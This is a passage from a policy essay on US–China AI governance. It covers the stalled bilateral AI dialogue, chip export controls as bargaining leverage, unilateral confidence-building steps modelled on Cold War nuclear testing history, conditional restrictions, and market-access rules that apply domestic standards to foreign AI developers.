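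Whether the dialogue has met depends on whether the talks just before the September summit count. American and Chinese teams discussed AI then during trade negotiations, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. The governments then promised another exchange in or by November, but had not announced a date as of 17 November. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for more coordination on AI safety. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (what the dialogue should discuss next) still described the session as due that month. There is no public sign that it took place.

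The results of the Shenzhen meeting are also unclear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement that does not appear in the Chinese account. The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two reports are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary or narrow, but a campaigner should not cite the guardrails as a limit China has accepted.

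Abiri, who wrote the article in Caixin, called the incident channel a good first step. The channel works only after something has gone wrong, so he proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A shared testing rule would need much less verification than a shared halt, since each government could examine the released model itself. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was more cautious in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She thought both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but that their competition made aggressive joint action very difficult.

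### Chips as a bargaining tool

A new American export rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres, inside or outside China, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, a Chinese laboratory could rent Nvidia chips in another country without importing any. According to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

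If that estimate is right, the United States has something valuable to trade. It could offer licences to Chinese data centres that accept inspection, so China would gain computing power if it accepted a limit and lose it if it cheated. Chips that report their location would help with enforcement.

A threat is useful in bargaining only if the country making it is willing to withdraw it. Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China chips no matter what it agrees to, which would leave Beijing nothing to gain by agreeing. Other hawks could sincerely offer to ease the controls and still fail to persuade Chinese officials, who have watched them grow stricter across two administrations. If those officials expect the controls to be permanent, they will do better to build their own chip industry as fast as they can. Chan's testimony that domestic firms already supply about two-fifths of China's AI chips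 suggests that they are doing so. Each chip China makes itself also weakens the American threat and is harder for foreign inspectors to trace.

The controls have also strained diplomacy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the new curbs among the sources of fresh friction at the summit. Yet they have not stopped the talks, and Bessent believes that the American lead made the talks possible. Controls may bring China into talks while also giving it a reason to race, and which effect is stronger probably depends on whether Washington says what it wants in return for lifting them.

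### Going first

A government can act without waiting for a treaty. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond however it likes. It keeps enough strength to defend itself, continues for a while even without a response, and takes a larger step if the rival responds. The concessions should be easy for the rival to verify itself.

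President Kennedy did something similar on 10 June 1963, when he declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Soviet newspapers printed his speech. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. But Kennedy was giving up little, because both superpowers had finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1962. The three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, and they all kept testing underground.

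Mikhail Gorbachev followed Osgood's advice more fully but got less in return. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, invited the United States to join him, and extended the pause several times. The Reagan administration replied that the Soviets had just completed a series of tests and that America needed more tests to modernise its weapons. The United States carried out more than twenty before the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987. Gorbachev did let American scientists install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the claim that the Soviets would never accept inspection. But even a clear, visible and patient initiative can fail if the other government wants to continue the activity.

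In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to take tactical nuclear weapons out of service, and they removed thousands of warheads without a treaty. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and he feared that it would lose control of its weapons. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two governments arranged no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

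These cases suggest that an AI initiative should start with a step that requires little sacrifice and that the other government might want to take anyway. The United States could ask its developers to hold each new frontier model for 30 days of tests, publish the results about dangerous abilities, and invite China to respond. A Chinese laboratory might respond by delaying the release of its weights to run the same tests. If nobody responded within six months, American developers could stop, having lost little. As in the assurance game, a small first step matters mainly because it can show each side that the other is willing to hold back.

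### Conditions that never come true

Few American AI bills make their restrictions depend on what other countries do. The data-centre bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 does so only for exports. It would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed protections for safety, workers and the environment, and ban exports of computing hardware to countries without similar laws. The export ban would discourage developers from moving data centres to a friendly country with weaker rules. But the halt would continue whatever China did, so the objection that unilateral restrictions handicap the United States applies to it in full.

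Some companies have put conditions in their safety policies. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* said that the company might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. A clause like this protects a careful company from losing customers to a careless one, but if every company adopted it, the least careful could lower the standard for all.

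Opponents of a rule can also propose a condition because they expect the rival never to meet it. The US Senate's 1997 climate resolution set a condition that negotiators had already ruled out, and both supporters and opponents of a treaty could vote for it. Similarly, someone who says the United States should slow AI development only when China verifiably does so may be stating a reasonable requirement or politely refusing to slow down.

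Whether the restriction applies by default matters more than the speaker's motives. If it starts only after the President certifies that China has acted, every dispute about the evidence delays it, and opponents gain by prolonging the dispute. If it applies at once and ends when the President shows that China has not followed, opponents have to produce the evidence. Kennedy's promise took the second form. The 90-day model clause falls in between, because the restriction applies automatically for the first 90 days, but a president who disliked it could then end it by declining to certify.

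In 2007 the European Union committed itself to cutting emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did, and offered to cut them by 30% if others made comparable efforts. It never judged that they had, so the official target stayed at 20%. The offer apparently won little from other governments, but the EU did not use that as a reason to do nothing. AI campaigners could likewise demand tests and disclosure unconditionally and make only a slowdown depend on what China does.

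A conditional demand is also harder to use as an excuse if it specifies the evidence required and a deadline. A condition like "when China is serious about safety" can stay unmet indefinitely. China might also fail to meet a condition that it admit inspectors to its ten largest data centres by a certain date, but everyone would know once the date had passed.

### Rules for foreign sellers

The EU's carbon border charge shows how a government can apply its standards to foreign producers. European factories pay for their carbon emissions, which gives a steelmaker a reason to move abroad. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods have also owed a charge for the emissions from making them, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A foreign government can therefore collect that money itself by taxing carbon. China began extending its carbon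 market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though it had long planned to do so.

California did the same for farm animals without using a tax. Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in less than 24 square feet each, wherever the farm is. Britain's sow-stall ban, by contrast, had not covered imports. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and produce almost none of it, so nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. They sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023 by five votes to four. The ruling helps states that want to regulate AI, because it rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely for changing how people do business elsewhere.

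An AI rule of this kind would require Chinese developers to meet the same standard as American ones before selling to Americans, as the EU AI Act already does for sales in Europe. It would answer the vape companies' complaint if officials enforced it.

Legislators would have to adapt the approach of California's Proposition 12 to models whose weights anyone can download. A Chinese laboratory that gives its model away may have no American office to fine and too little revenue to reach California's $500 million threshold. Officials could instead regulate the American cloud companies that host the model and the businesses that build products on it, just as Proposition 12 binds the shops that sell pork. They could not stop a determined person from running a copy at home.

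Foreign producers can also comply only in the markets that require it. A steel company can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, and a farmer can keep one barn that meets California's standards. A Chinese developer could submit a tested version of its model to American auditors while its own government used a version without safeguards. Market-access rules also do not bind the Chinese army, which has no need to sell in California, and a laboratory that uses a powerful model only to build the next one has no product for an auditor to examine. These rules can therefore answer most of the competitiveness argument, but they do not address the military part of the race argument.
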